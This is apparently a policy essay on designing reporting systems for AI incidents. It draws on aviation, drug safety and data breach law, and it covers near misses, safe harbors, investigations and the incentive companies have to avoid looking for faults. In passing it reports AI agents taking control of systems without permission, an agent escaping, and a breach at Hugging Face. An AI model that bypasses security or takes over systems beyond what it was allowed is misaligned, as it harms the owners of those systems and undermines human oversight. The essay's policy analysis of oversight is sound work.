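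Counting incidents over time is no easier. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the same database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2024 entries described one case each, but the 2025 entries covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases because a few of them summarized large numbers of conversations.

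The recorded harm therefore grew sixfold or at least five-thousandfold, depending on whether a researcher counts entries or cases. Like crash counts without mileage data, neither number is evidence that chatbots became more dangerous.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating trends in harm and use separately, and giving no estimate if the evidence is too thin for even a rough one. Developers have the best data on use, but reporting laws seldom require them to provide it. Gailmard and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem in their proposal for AI.

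### Lessons from older reporting systems

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim reviewed reporting in nine American industries for *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system by seven choices that its designers made:

| Choice | Main options |
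|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning how to prevent harm, or holding someone responsible for it |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, outsiders and governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the danger has developed | A flaw, a flaw exposed to real conditions, a near miss, or harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
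| What happens next | Sharing information, publishing it, an audit, or action by a regulator |

A reporting system's purpose affects most of the other choices in its design. A regulator that wants to punish careless companies needs to know who they are, but people are less candid with someone who can fine them, which makes it harder to learn from their errors. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both punishment and learning, and suggest that governments may need a separate system for each.

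An authority also can't expect the public to report problems to it directly. In a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency. The company that runs a chatbot will usually hear about an error long before a government agency does.

Gailmard and colleagues compared 11 reporting systems, including those for drugs, vaccines, near collisions between aircraft, and data breaches. They recommend a hybrid system for AI, in which the law would at first require developers to report only a narrow set of severe events, while anyone could voluntarily report less serious ones. Lawmakers would then adjust the set as they learned more, as California did when it added biometric data to its data breach law. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, proposed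 a hybrid system in 2024.

Both reviews are more useful for deciding how to build a reporting system than for deciding whether to build one. Wei and Heim acknowledge that they didn't weigh the costs and benefits of such a system, and that other policies might achieve the same goals better.

### How much goes unreported

The best-known measurement of under-reporting comes from drug safety. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. If users reported only 6% of a chatbot's failures, the first report would come, on average, at about the 17th failure.

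Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most of the reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Bird strikes are easy to recognize, and pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can all report them. Drug reactions are harder to recognize because they often look like ordinary illnesses. Similarly, bad medical advice from a chatbot is harder to recognize than an AI agent's intrusion into a well-monitored computer system.

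A legal duty changes who sends reports. According to another estimate in Wei and Heim's review, manufacturers with a duty to report send 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database. That figure doesn't measure how many events the manufacturers miss or leave out.

### How aviation protects people who report

Many proposals for AI are modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which since the 1970s has collected voluntary reports from people who work in American aviation. The reports go to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, because the FAA could punish a pilot who, for example, misread an instruction and flew at the wrong altitude.

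NASA removes anything that identifies the reporter. It returns the part of the form with the pilot's name and doesn't keep a copy. With certain exceptions, the FAA can't use the report to take action against the pilot. According to a comparison published by TinyFish, an AI company, the FAA also waives fines for unintentional violations that people report within 10 days. Crimes, accidents and repeat offenders don't qualify.

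The system has received more than 2 million reports and regularly issues warnings about hazards. Wei and Heim cite research finding that it has uncovered information that wasn't available elsewhere, and Gailmard and colleagues credit its anonymity with a significant improvement in aviation's safety culture. This is good evidence that protection persuades people to report their mistakes. It is much harder to tell how many crashes the system has prevented. Aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over those decades, and the whole American industry had access to the system, so there is no obvious comparison group.

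The railroads' experience suggests that simply copying this system may not work elsewhere. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar one, which NASA also runs, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing, since developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Labor unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programs, and the AI industry has almost no unions. However, the aviation system mainly protects individuals. A version for AI could take reports directly from engineers who think their employer has ignored a warning, so it would depend less on the company's willingness to cooperate.

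### What companies have said about their own reporting

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for AI companies' own frameworks for reporting serious incidents and found no information for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The companies may have had unpublished internal rules. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than a certain level of protection, and Google DeepMind aimed to share information about models whose abilities posed a serious public risk. Neither commitment would cover an error like the dosing assistant's.

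OpenAI and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered a survey question about how they respond to incidents. OpenAI described formal plans, staff on call and the ability to withdraw a model worldwide, as it had done with the flattering update. Z.ai said it could withdraw a model within 12 hours, had run at least one live emergency drill in the past year, and had contacts at government agencies for urgent risks.

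These are the companies' descriptions of themselves, and how well a plan works depends on the decisions people make under it. OpenAI had staff on call in June 2026, but they advised that its hacking test didn't need to stop. The answers are also mostly about fixing a problem, which a company can do without reporting it.

Several companies regularly published reports on criminals and governments misusing their products. A developer risks less by describing someone else's misconduct than by describing its own product's errors. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company has since begun to develop a framework for reporting serious cases in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, including during internal use.

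### Whether to require reports of near misses

Most of the reform proposals came after the Hugging Face breach, which California didn't consider reportable. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organization GovAI, recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses.

The main argument is that near misses are far more common than disasters. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1% caused major harm. A regulator that received reports only of major harm would learn from a tiny fraction of these incidents.

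The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, prefers voluntary sharing for near misses. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that broad or vague definitions would make important reports hard to find and lead companies to interpret the same rule differently. It also warns that companies will share less with each other if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report.

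The Frontier Model Forum's members would benefit from a narrower reporting duty, but the concern about the volume of reports is reasonable, and Gailmard and colleagues also recommend starting narrowly. Voluntary sharing is a weak substitute for required reporting, though. The members signed an agreement in 2025 to exchange information about security flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities, and have so far tested the arrangement only among themselves. The Forum reports that the agreement has led to concrete safety improvements, but doesn't describe any.

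A narrow definition can still include some near misses, as the FDA's rule on dangerous malfunctions does. An AI law could require a report whenever an agent takes control of a system without permission, as OpenAI's agents did several days before the breach.

Definitions also need to be hard to evade. Some states exempted encrypted data from their breach laws, and companies then didn't report breaches in which thieves had also stolen the encryption key. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's finding that complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

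The Forum also complains that short deadlines can force companies to guess at the cause. This problem is easier to solve. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could send a simple notice first and the details later if a full report would interfere with their response.

### Training, evaluation and internal use

GovAI also wants reporting duties to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Arnold and Llerena argue that developers will usually be the first to use their most capable models. If reporting begins only at release, governments could know less and less about the most advanced systems.

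OpenAI now agrees, at least in part. Its August request to California would also require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation. According to Constantin, the monitoring would look for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. In September, Lehane described a related duty for developers to give victims prompt written notice if a model got around another organization's security without permission and materially accessed, changed or destroyed protected systems or information.

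OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it identified them, so the duty to notify would have changed little in that case. It might have helped the Australian government, which waited a month. But the duty wouldn't cover a takeover of OpenAI's own systems, even though one such takeover was among the clearest warnings before the breach. OpenAI also supports federal reporting of other serious incidents, but Lehane's article doesn't specify which ones.

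The usual objection is cost. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura argues that monitoring throughout development would burden smaller developers and protect OpenAI from competition. A year earlier, OpenAI had itself warned that young companies often couldn't afford to comply with state rules.

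This objection is stronger against rules for every AI company than against rules for the few that train the largest models. SB 53 already has a high computing threshold, and Lehane wants federal requirements to exclude startups. Kimura accepts that the protections may be necessary even if they help OpenAI.

### Protecting companies that report

GovAI recommends testing safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports. Some evidence suggests that legal protection matters to individuals. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports for use in court. Companies may respond the same way, but a survey of doctors can't establish that.

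A safe harbor can encourage companies to report faults, but protecting them after an incident may make them less careful beforehand. Suppose a dangerous fault will cost a company $10 million in repairs and lost sales once it becomes public, plus a $5 million fine for carelessness. If the company hides the fault and someone discovers it, the company also pays $17.15 million for failing to report. Without a safe harbor, reporting the fault is cheaper than hiding it only if the chance of discovery is at least 47%. If a safe harbor waives the $5 million fine for companies that report, that threshold falls to 31%.

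The waiver therefore makes reporting more attractive. But the $5 million also gave the company a reason to look for the fault before release, and expecting a waiver weakens that reason. If the chance of discovery is only 20%, the company would still do better to stay silent, so the safe harbor would have no effect.

This drawback is smaller if the protection has limits. Gailmard and colleagues would deny it to companies guilty of misconduct or willful negligence. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, combines protection from liability with penalties for careless or deliberate misreporting. The drawback is smallest for near misses, because there are no victims to compensate. After an injury, lawmakers could waive the fine if the company reports promptly but still let the victim sue.

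### Who should investigate

A company's report on its own incident has the same weakness as a report on its own tests, since readers have to trust the company. GovAI recommends independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses. The EU's rules require an investigation by the company but not by an outsider.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents but has no power to regulate companies, is a useful model. It lets outside experts and affected companies take part in its investigations, and Wei and Heim think companies cooperate more readily because they gain access to the information gathered.

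The investigators who visited OpenAI could examine only what the company allowed. Investigators with legal powers could have asked when OpenAI detected the breach, whether there had been earlier warnings and how well it had secured the test. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to demand such details after a serious event, because nobody can list every relevant question in advance.

These powers would be of little use if the evidence were gone, so GovAI wants lawmakers to specify which data developers must preserve. It also wants more reliable ways to identify who is responsible for an AI agent. Hugging Face could reconstruct what the agents had done but could not tell whose they were. GovAI also recommends that developers plan how to fix the failures, that someone check whether they carried out those plans, and that other companies learn from the failures.

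Full investigations are expensive, and companies have legitimate secrets to protect, so governments would have to reserve them for a few incidents. Even a few investigations could matter a great deal for trust, because an investigator could compare the company's test results with what its model did.

### Confidential or public reports

Researchers can use public reports to find patterns that regulators have missed. Gailmard and colleagues describe a partnership between academics and regulators that began in 1998 and identified harmful reactions to cancer drugs and blood thinners that clinical trials hadn't detected. All 11 systems in their review give the public some access, though it may be limited to summaries or anonymized reports.

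AI incidents are harder to publish safely. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help an attacker or reveal trade secrets, and a company that expects bad publicity may report less. Publishing reports without names is a common compromise, but it works less well when there are only a few leading developers. Readers could probably have guessed from a few technical details who was responsible for many of the 2026 incidents.

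Arnold and Llerena are more concerned about reports that never reach officials who can act on them. Some state laws restrict how agencies share what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, even though the federal government is better placed to deal with threats to national security. Mengesha and colleagues point out that in Europe, reports about high-risk systems go to different authorities than reports about general-purpose models, and these authorities have no mandate to combine or publish them.

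The final version of the White House's framework for the most powerful AI models has no process for public incident reporting, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). It also reports that the White House planned to keep the framework secret.

### The reward for not looking

All of these designs share the weakness that a company can report only the errors it knows about. Suppose two companies' chatbots both give dangerous medical advice in 40 of every million conversations. Company A checks a million conversations a month and reports 40 cases. Company B checks none and reports two cases that users complained about. Company B looks 20 times safer than Company A and also spends less on staff.

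According to Arnold and Llerena, if a company must report what it learns from a risk assessment, but no rule specifies what the assessment has to include, the company has a reason to do a poor assessment or none at all. Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts a similar effect for product tests. In Figueroa and colleagues' model, firms end their search for harm early when a discovery would only get them fined.

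There is little direct evidence that AI companies behave this way, but Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep fewer records of security incidents when they fear the records will be used against them in court.

Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for the assessments. In the example, the law could require both companies to check 100,000 randomly chosen conversations a month. Each would then find about four cases, and B could no longer look safer by not checking any.

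Minimum requirements remove the reward for skipping required work, but not for skipping anything else. Company A still has little reason to check the other 900,000 conversations. A developer could satisfy a rule requiring 2,000 dosing questions by writing all of them in kilograms. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymize their reports, so that companies don't suffer for looking harder for errors. Regulators could also use the reports to improve the minimum requirements.

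Another approach is to punish companies for not knowing about faults they could have found, as American consumer-product law does. To apply that rule to a chatbot, a court would have to decide how much testing and monitoring is reasonable. It would still be setting a testing standard, but less clearly and only after the harm had occurred. Outsiders can expose some companies that don't look for faults in their products, but they are unlikely to notice faults like the sepsis alarm's missed cases.

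Some recent proposals combine the two kinds of duty. OpenAI has asked California to require developers to monitor models during training as well as report what happens. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, combines incident reporting with independent audits, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

If Arnold and Llerena are right about the incentive, a duty to report must be combined with rules on testing and monitoring. If a government relaxed those rules because it now received incident reports, developers could more easily avoid discovering the faults they would have to report.
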